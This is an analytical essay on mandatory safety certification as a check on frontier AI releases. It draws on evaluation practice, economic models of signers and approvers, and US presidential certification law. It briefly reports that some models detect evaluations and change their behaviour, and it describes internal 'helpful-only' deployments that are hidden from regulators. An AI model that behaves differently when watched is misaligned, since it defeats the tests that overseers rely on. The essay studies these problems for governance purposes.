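# Mandatory safety certification as a constraint on decisions to deploy frontier AI

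## What a certification requirement is

A certification requirement lets someone act only after a named person or body has stated in writing that specified facts are true. Legislators use such requirements where a mistake would have serious consequences and they cannot check the facts themselves. US law on foreign aid contains one, reprinted in LegalFix's *Annual certification procedures*. Aid withheld from a country stays withheld unless the President certifies to Congress that the country cooperated fully with the United States against drug trafficking during the previous year, or took adequate steps on its own. The President can instead cite vital national interests.

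Researchers, companies and legislators have discussed similar requirements for the most capable AI models. A hypothetical rule could bar a company from releasing a model unless its chief executive certifies that the model cannot materially help a novice make a biological weapon. Such a rule might keep a dangerous model off the market, or it might only add paperwork without changing any release.

### Frontier models and the evidence before a release

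A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines the term by danger, as a highly capable foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. The word "could" is deliberate, because nobody can reliably predict which models will have such capabilities. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) points out that developers and governments often learn what a system can do only after training, or even after deployment. A rule about release therefore has to apply to models that may prove harmless.

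Companies look for dangerous abilities with capability tests, which measure what a model can do. For biological weapons, testers may compare the model's answers with those of experts, or run an uplift trial, in which some novices attempt a task with the model's help and others attempt it without. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes how Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of its earlier models. Anthropic ran uplift trials, tested whether the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions.

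A safeguard test measures whether the protections around a model hold. Testers try to get the model to answer requests it was trained to refuse, or to get requests past the filters that screen its inputs and outputs. A model can show dangerous capabilities in a capability test and still do well on a safeguard test. OpenAI found that, before it added protections, its research tool, deep research, came close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

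Neither kind of test is conclusive. Some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the press release for an international survey of the science. A good result may therefore show little more than how the model behaves when it is being tested.

A company safety framework links the results to a decision. In it, a developer publishes which capabilities would call for stronger protection and what it will do if it finds them. Companies began publishing these frameworks voluntarily in September 2023, and METR counted twelve by December 2025, nine of them with conditions for halting a deployment. Some contain a rule very close to the invented one. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives people with basic technical training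 meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists several ways a developer can deploy a model, including gradual release, access for selected users, and hosted access, where the company runs the model on its own computers and customers send requests. A company can switch off a hosted model, but it cannot recall a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) once others have downloaded them.

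Companies may also use a model internally before or without any public release, which is called internal deployment. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe how this use can differ from public use. Staff may use a "helpful-only" version, designed to comply with any request, and may let it read proprietary code, run programs on company servers or launch the training of other models. Customers and outside researchers don't see this activity, so regulators get few signals that anything has gone wrong.

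### The six parts

Every certification requirement has an action, a certifier, a predicate fact (the fact that must be certified before the action is allowed), a standard of certainty, a default if nobody signs, and a penalty for a false certificate. The invented rule specifies four of these. The action is release, the certifier is the chief executive, and the predicate fact is that the model cannot materially help a novice make a biological weapon. The words "no release unless" set the default, which is that the model cannot be released without a signature. The rule does not specify a standard of certainty or a penalty. Suppose the legislature adds both, so that the chief executive must have "reasonable assurance" and pays a large personal fine for a certificate she knew to be false.

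If the action that requires a certificate changes from "release" to "release or internal use", the executive has to sign much earlier, before her own engineers start working with the model. If it is narrowed to "publication of the weights", the company may offer the model to millions of people through its website without a certificate. Drafters may also cover more than they intend. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internal deployment, examined more than 20 legal texts and found that in most of them "deploy" could extend beyond public or commercial release.

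Certifiers differ in their knowledge and interests. The head of biological testing has read the results but works for the chief executive. A government institute gains nothing from the release but may lack the staff to complete the certification.

The predicate fact is the easiest part to weaken without anyone noticing. If "the model cannot materially help a novice" is replaced with "the company has completed its biological tests and the results fell below its threshold", the executive can sign with confidence, and the certificate can be true even though the model is dangerous. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards institute NIST, describes a similar mistake in which a standard for the electrical safety of a coffee pot covers the cord but not the heating element.

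Even the original wording leaves things open. "The model" might mean the helpful-only version or the one with its safeguards on. "Materially" needs a baseline, such as a novice with a search engine. The fact also needs a date, since a company may retrain a model or connect it to new tools after the signature. A legislature that tried to escape these details by requiring the executive to certify that the model is "safe" would be worse off. The Committee for Justice, an American advocacy group, argues that no amount of testing can support that statement about a system that keeps changing and depends on its context. It cites an investigation of an AI incident that took six days on site and roughly $400,000 in donated credits for model use, and still yielded only preliminary, qualified answers. This tells against "safe" as a predicate fact more than against a narrow one. (How far a certifier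 can state a fact at all, as opposed to a judgement, is a separate difficulty.)

Whether an executive may sign depends on how certain the rule requires her to be. Suppose the tests leave her thinking there is a 5 per cent chance that the model could help a novice. She may sign if the rule requires her to think it more likely than not that the model couldn't, but not if it requires her to be 99 per cent sure. "Reasonable assurance" falls somewhere between these standards, so two honest executives with the same test results could disagree about whether it is met.

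Deemed approval, which lets a release go ahead if no certificate has arrived within a set period such as 30 days, can undo a certification requirement, because the chief executive need only wait. It makes sense only where the certifier is someone other than the person who wants to act, and even then the rule's effect depends on the certifier's workload. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) makes this criticism of a proposed framework for mandatory testing by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. The centre could not block a release, and developers could ship once its deadline had passed, so the framework would constrain them only as far as the centre's capacity allowed. A draft bill that Anthropic has pitched to US lawmakers goes further in the same direction, judging by CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.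 The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model, and the company could carry on until the judge did so.

The last part of the requirement is a fine for false certification, without which an executive who wants to release a model has little to lose by signing. If the fine applies only when she knows the certificate is false, it deters lying but gives her some reason not to investigate closely, because she can't be fined for problems she never learned about. If it applies to any false certificate, she has a reason to order more tests or not sign.

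### Licences, reports and other neighbours

Several other instruments produce a document around a risky action, and people often use their names interchangeably.

| Instrument | How it works | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | A named person states that a fact holds, and the action waits for the statement. | A garage confirms that a car's brakes work before the owner may drive it for another year. |
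| Licence | An authority gives permission, and may weigh much more than one fact in doing so. | A council allows a bar to sell alcohol. |
| Reporting mandate | Someone must disclose an action or its grounds, and may act whatever the disclosure contains. | A traveller declares a large sum of cash at the border and keeps it. |
| Audit | An examiner checks records against requirements and reports the result. | An accountant goes through a sports club's books after the end of the year. |
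| Safety case | A structured argument, with evidence, supports the claim that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. | A fairground operator assembles the load calculations and inspection records for a new ride. |
| Waiver | Someone has the power to let the action go ahead without the certificate. | A head teacher lets a pupil join a school trip without the signed medical form. |
| Warranty | A seller promises to put things right if a stated fact proves false. | A shop replaces a kettle that fails within two years. |

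Safety cases and licences can be combined. Belfield proposes that, before starting a large training run, a developer submit a structured case that the run is acceptably safe, as operators do for nuclear power plants. A regulator's approval, based on the evidence in that case, would be a licence. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) likewise describes "approval regulation" for AI as a licensing and certification framework.

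A government can also require a licence without stating what a developer must show to get one, which leaves executives unable to work out what to test for. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, written when the US government was restricting access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, complains that companies needed permission in practice, but nobody, including the administration, knew which safety standards would earn it.

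American statutes use the word "certification" loosely. A provision on leases of defence equipment, published by GovInfo, the government's official publisher, requires the President to send Congress a "written certification" that specifies the recipient, the equipment and its value, the terms, and a justification. The lease does not depend on any fact being true, so this is a reporting requirement. Another provision, on aid to countries that receive nuclear equipment (GovInfo), lets the President give otherwise prohibited aid by certifying, among other things, that ending it would seriously harm vital US interests. This certification functions as a waiver. Congress openly labelled a similar exception "Waiver" in a ban on aid to certain governments that supply lethal military equipment (GovInfo). To use it, the President must find the aid important to the national interest and report to Congress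 at least 15 days before committing the money.

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A duty to publish or report does not by itself require any fact to be established before a model is released.

Under the international standard on conformity assessment, quoted in Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a statement of conformity does not by itself provide a contractual or legal guarantee. If the chief executive's certificate proves false, the people harmed have no claim based on the certificate alone unless the legislature creates one.

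### Signing for oneself and signing for others

The invented rule is an example of self-certification, because the organisation that wants to release the model also makes the statement. Independent certification comes from a body that neither takes the action nor profits from it. Standards bodies would not call self-certification "certification". NIST's glossary entry *Certification* defines the term as written assurance by a third party, and Carnahan and Phelps call a manufacturer's own statement a "supplier's declaration of conformity". Legislators do not follow this usage, as the President's certificates show, so the practical definition is the wider one that includes both kinds.

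Carnahan and Phelps also say that a supplier's own declaration is generally considered enough when the consequences of a defect are low, when suitable penalties exist for selling a defective product, or when the product can be withdrawn from the market. The consequences are far from low if a model could help someone make biological weapons. Whether suitable penalties exist depends on how the legislature drafts the rule. Whether a model can be withdrawn depends on how it was released, because a developer can take down a hosted model within an hour but cannot recall published weights. By these criteria, the case for self-certification is weakest for open-weight models with dangerous biological abilities.

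The party that signs a certification can be different from the party that does the testing. A supplier can base its own declaration on an outside laboratory's results, and a chief executive could do the same. This may improve the evidence, but it leaves the decision to sign with someone who stands to gain from the release.

### What counts as an effect

Suppose a company builds ten models, two of them dangerous. With no certification requirement, the chief executive would withhold one of the dangerous models, which alarmed her, and release the other nine. The legislature then passes the requirement, and she certifies those nine and declines to certify the tenth. The requirement has not changed her decisions, and one of the nine certificates is false. It could still appear to have stopped the tenth model, because every released model has a certificate and the withheld one does not.

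Behaviour that complies with a rule looks the same whether or not the rule caused it, a problem that Bradley and Morrison (2013) call "observational equivalence" in *Presidential Power, Historical Practice, and Legal Constraint*. Their example is the US debt ceiling. In 2011 some commentators argued that President Obama could exceed the legal limit on federal borrowing without Congress. He did not try, but the reason may have been the law or political considerations. A breach is just as ambiguous, since the decision-maker may have given the law some weight but found other considerations stronger. Bradley and Morrison conclude that law constrains when it "exerts some force on decisionmaking because of its status as law", and that it must at least be capable of changing the decision. They concede that this is a low standard. A rule would meet it even if it mattered only when the other considerations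 were almost evenly balanced.

A certification requirement should meet a higher bar. It should be judged by whether it stops, delays or alters actions the same decision-maker would otherwise have taken, and whether those actions are the dangerous ones. If the executive in the example now holds back three models, both dangerous ones and one harmless one, the rule has stopped two additional releases, one of them dangerous. If she releases the same nine models but spends two months strengthening the safeguards on the dangerous one, the rule has altered an action even though the number of releases is unchanged. If she delays all nine by two months and changes nothing else, the rule has a real downside and only a doubtful benefit.

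A certification requirement can also encourage deployment. Bradley and Morrison observe that a legal opinion from the Justice Department may enable a President as well as restrain him, because he can cite it to defend a controversial step. Similarly, a signed certificate could lead a hesitant chief executive to release a model she would otherwise have withheld, because she could cite the certificate to defend her decision.

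A certification requirement may also move dangerous use inside the company instead of preventing it. Helen Toner, interim executive director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, objects to barriers on release in remarks reproduced by Encode. She argues that many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use their models internally, and that a barrier to release would do nothing about those risks while prolonging the period in which only the company has access. Her objection applies fully to the invented rule as worded. A model that the executive will not certify is still running on the company's servers, perhaps with its safeguards off, so a fair count of what the rule prevented has to include what the company does with the model there.

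## How a required signature can change a decision

A chief executive who must sign a safety certificate before a release may decide differently for several reasons. She may fear a penalty for lying, learn something unwelcome while preparing to sign, or worry about who will read the certificate later. Staff may refuse to supply the evidence she needs, and the wait for her signature may give others time to object. Any of these mechanisms can fail, and if all of them do, the requirement produces a certificate without affecting the decision.

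### Five routes and how they fail

A financial penalty can deter someone from signing a false certificate, but it fails when nobody is likely to discover the falsehood, when the penalty is small compared with the gain from release, or when the company pays it for her. *Battle for our Souls* (2023), a law review article that draws on psychological research, argues that law also deters by expressing social condemnation. It holds that condemnation must be combined with individual liability and with corporate liability that removes the expected profit from misconduct.

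Forced inquiry means that the executive who signs must investigate something she would otherwise have ignored. To state that a model cannot materially help a novice, she may have to order an uplift trial, but she need not order one if she certifies only that the company has completed its tests. Inquiry also competes with development for staff and computing power. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, give the example of an OpenAI team that worked on long-term risks. The company promised the team 20 per cent of its computing resources, never delivered them, and later disbanded the team.

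The delay before signing helps only if someone uses it. While the company prepares the certificate, engineers can repair a filter and outside testers can report a problem. Neither happens if the company sets the release date first and schedules the signature for the day before.

The requirement can also give subordinates leverage. The chief executive can ignore the head of biological testing if she only advises. Once the chief executive needs the test report to sign safely, the head of testing can withhold it until somebody fixes the problem. She loses that leverage if the chief executive can replace her or get a milder report from another team. Severe penalties on the company may not help her either. Hamdani and Klement, writing about corporate criminal liability, argue that harsh penalties on a whole professional firm might discourage monitoring for misconduct. Staff who think one bad finding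 could ruin their employer may prefer not to make it.

Finally, a certificate leaves a record that a court, a board of directors or a journalist can later compare with what the executive's staff knew when she signed it. The record has little effect if it stays secret, is too vague to disprove, or can be read only by people without the power to act.

### A model of the signer's choice

The following model is an original illustration with invented numbers, not a finding from the literature. The executive gains *b* if she acts. If the predicate fact is false, she bears a loss *H*. With probability *q* somebody also discovers that the certificate was false, and she pays a penalty *L*. Let *p* be her own estimate of the probability that the fact is false. Acting is then worth *b* − *p*(*H* + *qL*) to her, and holding back is worth nothing, so she signs and acts as long as

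*p* < *b* / (*H* + *qL*).

The right-hand side is her risk threshold, the highest probability of falsehood at which she would still sign and act.

The gain *b* is everything she gets by acting instead of holding back, such as revenue, a bonus or a lead over a rival. For a US President certifying that Pakistan had no nuclear device, it included good relations with an ally. The loss *H* is what she would suffer from a disaster even if no certificate existed, including damage to her company and reputation. It excludes harm to everyone else.

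| Situation | *b* | *H* | *q* | *L* | Risk threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 100 | 300 | – | 0 | 33% |
| Moderate penalty | 100 | 300 | 0.5 | 200 | 25% |
| Large penalty | 100 | 300 | 0.5 | 500 | 18% |
| Large penalty during a race | 200 | 300 | 0.5 | 500 | 36% |

With no penalty, the requirement to sign leaves the threshold at 33 per cent. The large penalty lowers it to 18 per cent, but this changes her decision only if her estimate is between 18 and 33 per cent. With or without the rule, she would release the model if her estimate were below that range and withhold it if her estimate were above.

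The race doubles *b* because the first company to release takes customers from the others. Without any penalty, this would raise her threshold to 67 per cent, so the penalty still lowers it considerably. Even so, she accepts slightly more risk than she would with no race and no rule. Competition may therefore offset the effect of a fine that a legislature set before the race began.

Competition can also affect the search for dangers. Figueroa and colleagues model companies that divide limited resources between developing a product and investigating its harms. In a winner-take-all market, each company investigates less than a monopolist would, because time spent investigating weakens its competitive position. Total investigation can still rise, because several companies are looking and only one has to find the problem.

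The formula's most important assumption, which may not hold for a real signer, is that she gains *b* whether or not the fact is true. This fits a bonus paid on release day better than revenue that arrives over ten years. If she lost the gain whenever the fact was false, her threshold would be 25 per cent without a penalty and 15 per cent with the large one. The formula also assumes that she weighs gains and losses by their average value, so an executive who dislikes gambling would be more cautious than it predicts. Finally, it assumes that she loses only the gain if she refuses to sign, and that the penalty applies to every false certificate somebody discovers. Real signers may not meet these assumptions either.

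The other routes change the model's variables. Inquiry and evidence from subordinates change *p*. A record raises *q* because it makes a false statement easier to prove. Delay may lower *b* if the release is worth less in two months, and it allows time for new evidence to change *p*.

The public might not accept any of these thresholds. Suppose that, counting everyone affected, a release brings a benefit of 100 but does 10,000 of damage if the fact is false. The public would want the executive to stop at a 1 per cent risk. To bring her threshold that low with *q* at 0.5, the penalty would have to be 19,400, nearly forty times the large penalty in the table. It would have to be larger still if the authorities were less likely to catch a false certificate. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, reason similarly about companies whose employees break the law. Under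 the regime they favour for the widest use, even a company that has met all its duties to prevent and report misconduct would pay the harm divided by the probability of detection.

### Why a signer might not look

A penalty that applies only to knowing falsehood can leave an executive better off not knowing whether what she signs is true. Suppose the executive who faces the large penalty and no race estimates a 20 per cent chance that the fact she must certify is false. She can order a free test, which is equally likely to give a clean result, lowering her estimate to 10 per cent, or a worrying one, raising it to 30 per cent. Assume that if she signs after a worrying result and the fact turns out to be false, a court would treat her signature as a knowing falsehood.

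If she signs without testing, she risks only her own loss *H*, and the release is worth 40 to her on average. If she tests and the result is clean, the release is worth 70. If the result is worrying, signing would expose her to the penalty, so she doesn't sign and gets nothing. Testing first is therefore worth 35 on average, less than signing without testing, even though the test is free.

| The penalty applies to | Value of deciding without the test | Value of testing first | What she does |
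|---|---|---|---|
| No certificate | 40 | 40 | Releases, whatever a test would find |
| A falsehood she knew of | 40 | 35 | Releases without testing |
| Any false certificate | 0 | 22.5 | Tests, and releases only after a clean result |
| A falsehood she knew of or had not tested for | 0 | 35 | Tests, and releases only after a clean result |

The penalty for knowing falsehood is counterproductive here, because it gives the signer a reason to refuse a test to which she would otherwise have been indifferent. Under the same penalty, a conclusive test would be worth 80 to her, since it would save her from a loss of 300 whenever the model was dangerous. She is better off not knowing when a bad result would create liability but would not be enough on its own to change her decision. Tests of frontier models often give results of that kind.

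A possible remedy, based on the last row of the table, is to penalise a false certificate only if the signer knew of the problem or failed to run a specified set of tests. This leads to the same behaviour as penalising every false certificate, but spares an executive who tested properly and was unlucky. It depends on the specified tests being able to detect the danger. If the legislature chooses poor tests, an executive can run them, sign, and escape the penalty even though a dangerous model is on the market.

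In a theoretical paper, Figueroa and colleagues study a regulator who acts after a product is on sale and can impose fines only with proof of harm. If the regulator allows products whose harm is unknown, a company gains nothing by investigating and risks a fine, so it does not investigate. If the regulator bans such products but fines known harm so heavily that no profit remains, the company still has no reason to investigate. It does so only if the evidence could allow it to sell the product and still make a profit. A certification requirement that bars release by default meets the first of these conditions, because the company needs evidence to enter the market. The paper mainly concerns products that a company cannot easily modify after discovering the harm, a description that fits published weights better than a hosted model.

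Experimental evidence suggests that people claim ignorance when they could be fined for lying. In *Evasive Lying in Strategic Communication*, Khalmetski, Rockenbach and Werner (2017) recruited 282 people in Cologne to play advisers and investors. Each adviser sent an investor a message about an investment, sometimes after learning whether it was good or bad, and earned more if the investor invested. In some groups, advisers who lied about whether the investment was good or bad paid a small fine if the investor invested.

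When advisers could say only "good" or "bad", the fine raised the rate of truth-telling about bad investments from 29.7 to 50.0 per cent. When they could also claim not to know, which carried no fine, truth-telling went from 25.8 to 23.9 per cent and false claims of ignorance rose from 11.4 to 26.7 per cent. Unlike an executive who never orders the test, these advisers knew the answer and pretended not to. The fine was also only a third of what the adviser gained from an investment. The experiment is still directly relevant to how a certificate is worded, because the wording "we are aware of no evidence that the model can help a novice" lets a signer avoid a penalty in much the same way as claiming not to know.

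### Penalties that nobody can collect

A signer cannot pay a penalty larger than their assets. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, shows that someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. His larger example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that might build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Because the utility can lose no more than its $100 million, it may build a plant it should not build, and may then spend too little on running it safely.

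In the model, if the executive can lose no more than 500 to a fine, her threshold falls no lower than 18 per cent, however large the statutory fine. The disaster may also reduce her wealth, leaving less for a fine to take. For example, if she owns 400 and the disaster costs her 300, a fine can take only the remaining 100, and her threshold falls no lower than 29 per cent. The same limit applies to a company if the accident that exposes its false certificate also bankrupts it.

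Some signers escape penalties because nobody catches them, and others because they cannot pay. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan note that earlier writers treated these problems as one, and propose separating them. The distinction matters to a drafter because better inspection raises *q* but doesn't make signers able to pay. A richer co-signer increases the penalty a court can collect, without making detection more likely.

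Shavell considers several remedies. One is to extend liability to parties that have assets and can control the injurer, as a parent company can control a subsidiary. Another is compulsory insurance, which works well if insurers can observe the insured party's level of care and charge accordingly. If they cannot, the insured party may take less care than before, since it no longer risks even its own assets. An AI company's insurer could check whether it had run a test but would struggle to judge the test's quality. A third remedy is to require a minimum level of assets. Shavell's later paper, *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005), warns that such requirements may undesirably keep parties with few assets out of an activity. For frontier AI, they would favour the largest companies.

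A prison sentence does not depend on the signer's wealth, so Shavell includes criminal liability among the remedies, though he notes that it is costly for society to impose. He also lists direct safety regulation, which requires the injurer to take specified steps before starting the activity. A certification requirement can do the same if the certificate depends on steps that somebody checks before release. It then relies much less on what a court can collect afterwards.

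The largest accidents may also destroy or disable whoever would investigate and punish. An executive considering the release of a pathogen that kills much of the population has no reason to include a fine in her calculation. If such outcomes make up half of the cases in which her certificate is false, the average *q* falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and her threshold under the large penalty rises from 18 to 24 per cent. If they make up all of those cases, the threshold returns to 33 per cent. She may still hold back because the catastrophe would kill her too, but that fear is part of *H* and she would have it without a certificate.

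Inspectors can partly avoid this problem by looking for false certificates before any harm occurs. They could repeat a sample of the company's tests in the week after the signature and penalise a false statement even if nobody had yet misused the model. Early discovery is worth more if someone can still reverse the release. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) examines activities whose effects become clearer only after they begin, when they are hard to undo. Publishing a model's weights is an extreme case because it is especially hard to reverse.

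### What a reader can learn from a certificate

The certificate matters partly because it affects the signer. Directors, regulators and customers may also learn from it, and economists have studied how much such statements can convey when the person making them has a stake in the answer.

A statement is "cheap talk" if making it has no direct consequences for the speaker, whether it is true or false. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses an informed sender who reports to a receiver, whose decision then affects them both. When their interests differ, the sender cannot credibly report the exact facts, because she would be tempted to shade them. She can credibly report only a broad range that contains the truth, and this range tends to widen as their interests move apart.

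A standard example shows how coarse the report can be. Suppose a model's safety is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The regulator wants to grant exactly as much freedom as the safety level warrants, and the company wants 0.1 more. In the most informative outcome, the company can convey only whether safety is below or above 0.3. If the company wants an extra 0.25 or more, it can convey nothing. A chief executive who wants to release every model and faces no penalty for a false certificate will sign every time, so a sensible reader will likewise learn nothing from her signature.

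Signers usually do lose something by lying, whether through penalties, the effort of falsifying data, or conscience. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds such a loss to the cheap-talk model and finds that almost every sender exaggerates. Senders with low values make distinguishable claims, each somewhat higher than the truth, while those near the top all make the highest claim available. The receiver expects exaggeration and discounts the claims, so she is not fooled on average. Because of that discount, an honest report would make a sender look worse than she is, so senders keep exaggerating. When lying carries a larger loss, they exaggerate less and the receiver learns more, but some senders still make the same highest claim.

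For certificates that award a grade, Kartik's result predicts that grades will be inflated and that very safe and fairly safe models will share the top one. A yes-or-no certificate has no lower grades, so everyone who signs falls into the same group. In the illustration with the large penalty, an informed reader can infer from a signature that the executive put the danger below 18 per cent, but not whether the estimate was 17 per cent or 0.1 per cent, or whether it was any good.

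Laboratory evidence gives the theory some support. de Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) tested communication by costless messages and by spending money, and found that Kartik's model with lying costs fitted their data best. However, readers may not discount biased advice enough. In an experiment by Chung and Harbaugh, decision-makers partially discounted a recommendation when they knew the expert favoured it. Khalmetski and colleagues cite evidence from financial markets that small investors do not seem to allow for the upward bias in analysts' recommendations. If customers read a company's own certificate the same way, it could make them too trusting.

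Kartik also considers vague statements. If the receiver knows that the sender has the facts, she can assume the worst that a vague claim allows, so the sender gains nothing from vagueness. Investors in the Cologne experiment could not assume the worst when an adviser said "I don't know", because some advisers really did not know. If a rule makes companies run specified tests and publish the fact that they ran them, they can no longer claim ignorance, and a reader can treat a hedged certificate with suspicion.

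### Testing until the approver is satisfied

When someone else decides whether to accept the certificate, the company also has to choose how much evidence to gather. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a company that pays for research and wants approval whether or not its product is good, and an approver who wants to accept only good products. The company cannot hide its results, but it can decide when to stop testing. If it can make a single take-it-or-leave-it request, it stops as soon as the evidence is just enough to persuade the approver, because further tests could only put the approval at risk.

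Suppose an approver gains 1 from a safe model and loses 9 from a dangerous one. She will approve a model once she is 90 per cent sure that it is safe, and the company stops testing at that point. If half of all models are safe and testing is almost free, she approves every safe model and one in nine dangerous ones, even though the company reports every result truthfully. Anyone drafting a certification rule should therefore expect the evidence behind certificates to cluster just above the required standard.

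Giving the approver power to demand more research raises the standard, but it can also lead the company to abandon a good product. The company pays for the tests, so it gives up sooner when early results are poor and the standard is high. Henry and Ottaviani find that an approver who can commit to a standard in advance should set it lower than the one she would insist on case by case. The company then does more research, and both sides are better off. This supports publishing the standard for AI certificates before testing begins, as long as the approver keeps to it when a result falls just short.

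If research is free and immediate, an approver who commits to a standard can approve every good product and no bad ones. If research is expensive or delay does a lot of damage, leaving more authority with the company can be better for society, because a strict approver causes too many good products to fail. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Loseto, Henry and Ottaviani, 2022) compares liability, later withdrawal and prior authorisation, and likewise concludes that authorisation should be lenient wherever regulators use it. These results depend on weighing the value of products lost against the harm from bad ones approved, so the case for strictness grows with the possible harm. They therefore give little support for a lenient standard for models that might help build a biological weapon.

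Under self-certification, the company has no separate approver to persuade. The executive pays for the research and makes the decision, so she keeps testing as long as the next result is worth its cost to her. If most of the harm from a mistake would fall on other people, she stops too early, even if she is honest. A penalty for false certificates gives her more to lose from a mistake, and so a reason to pay for more tests before she signs.

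## Facts, judgements, waivers and the courts

A penalty for false certification deters people only if someone can show that a certificate was false. This is easier to show when the signer certified a fact than when she certified a judgement. It also depends on who may take the matter to court and what the court is willing to examine. American law on presidential findings has dealt with these problems since the country's early years, when Congress began making presidential powers conditional on findings of fact.

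### Facts and judgements

Roisman (2019), in *Presidential Factfinding*, sorts presidential powers into three types. A pure fact power depends on a description or prediction of the world and leaves no policy choice. Under an 1866 statute, for example, the President could lift a ban on importing cattle if the imports carried no danger of spreading contagious disease. A mixed power requires both a fact and a judgement. Before making certain trade agreements, for example, the President must conclude that existing duties are "unduly burdening and restricting" American foreign trade. Economists can estimate how much trade the duties prevent, but whether the burden is undue is a policy question. A pure discretion power, such as the veto, requires no finding. Roisman treats the types as points on a spectrum and doubts that any presidential power is purely discretionary.

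Presidents signed certificates that Pakistan "does not possess a nuclear device", which is a purely factual claim. A president may have to infer whether it is true from incomplete intelligence, but inspectors with full access could settle it. The drafter still has to define "device", because a country that keeps all the parts in separate buildings and could assemble them in a day arguably doesn't possess one.

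The phrase "is making a concerted effort" mixes fact and judgement. Suppose a President must certify that a foreign government is making a concerted effort to stop its army from killing civilians. It may be a fact that the government has prosecuted eleven officers, but whether that amounts to a concerted effort is a judgement on which honest people could differ. The phrase is also about effort, not results, so a rise in killings would not prove the certificate false.

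The phrase "poses no unreasonable risk" suits AI statutes because it covers dangers nobody has listed. It combines an estimate of probability with a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, and later events rarely disprove either. If a chief executive puts the chance of disaster at 1 per cent, a disaster would not prove her estimate wrong, and the absence of one would not prove the risk was acceptable. A challenger would have to attack the way she reached her conclusion, for instance by showing that she ignored a test result.

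Congress sometimes requires one certificate to cover very different kinds of claim. Roisman cites a condition on aid to a Palestinian Authority controlled by Hamas. The President had to certify that the Authority had publicly acknowledged Israel's right to exist, which anyone could check, and that it was "ensuring democracy", which is much harder to verify.

Roisman argues that broad wording does not free a President from investigating, because even a judgement about the national interest rests on facts. He argues that the Constitution imposes a duty to find those facts honestly and after reasonable inquiry, which means considering the evidence at hand and seeking more when the decision is important enough to justify the effort. The Constitution requires the President to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed", and dictionaries of the period defined "faithfully" partly as "honestly".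 Roisman adds that a President who could invent the facts would in effect be making the law instead of carrying it out.

He also finds support in the advice of government lawyers. In 1964, civil rights groups wanted federal forces to prevent further violence against activists in Mississippi. Deputy Attorney General Nicholas Katzenbach advised that, "as a matter of wisdom as well as of law", the government needed more evidence that state and local officials could not keep order.

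The Supreme Court has never directly decided whether this duty exists, and Roisman concedes that many presidential findings have fallen short of it. He argues that the duty can matter even if no court enforces it. Government lawyers must approve many actions beforehand, and a lawyer who accepts the duty can refuse approval until someone has looked at the evidence. The head of biological testing has the same kind of leverage over a chief executive who needs her report.

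Roisman points out in a later article, *The President's Subjective and Objective Legal Obligations*, that Congress words its conditions in two ways. Some statutes grant a power when a condition exists, and others grant it when the President "finds" or "determines" that the condition exists. An action based on an honest and properly considered mistake about the condition is lawful if the statute requires only a finding, but unlawful if it requires the condition itself.

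Most certification requirements call only for a statement, so an honest but mistaken certificate satisfies them. A stricter law could allow a model's release only if the chief executive certifies a required fact and that fact is true. The company would then bear the risk of an honest error, much as it would under a penalty for any false certificate.

### How drafting loosens a certificate

A low standard of certainty can weaken a certificate, as can a vague condition. When a statute does not specify how sure the President must be, his own lawyers may decide. Roisman quotes an Attorney General who advised in 1860 that, before calling out the militia, the President needed "clear evidence" that the courts could not enforce the law. In opinions on military action in Haiti in 2004 and Libya in 2011, Justice Department lawyers asked only whether the President "could reasonably" reach the relevant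 conclusion. These opinions concerned different powers, so they do not prove that the standard has steadily declined. But they show how much discretion a President has when the statute sets no standard, since evidence from which he could reasonably conclude one thing may also support the opposite.

A waiver can put off a requirement for years. The Jerusalem Embassy Act of 1995 required the government to move the American embassy in Israel to Jerusalem, but let the President suspend the requirement when necessary to protect national security interests. Successive presidents did so, and the embassy did not move until 2018.

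The drug certification law has a stricter waiver. A President who cites "vital national interests" must describe them and weigh the risk to them against the risk from the foreign country's failure to cooperate. Congress then has 30 days to disapprove by joint resolution, which the President can veto. The President must therefore give reasons, but doesn't have to state anything that an opponent could easily prove false.

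The same law also shows that a certificate permits an action without compelling it. The Justice Department's *Alternatives for the Imposition of Conditions on the Certification* (1996) considers how the President could use certification to put pressure on a country. It notes that aid to a certified country "may" be spent, where Congress could have written "shall". The President could therefore certify a country under the waiver and withhold the money until the country met his conditions. Even if it failed to meet them, it would stay certified until the next annual decision. The department's lawyers thought this more flexible than refusing certification and reversing the refusal later, because a reversal would require a fundamental change in the country's government or in the conditions behind the refusal.

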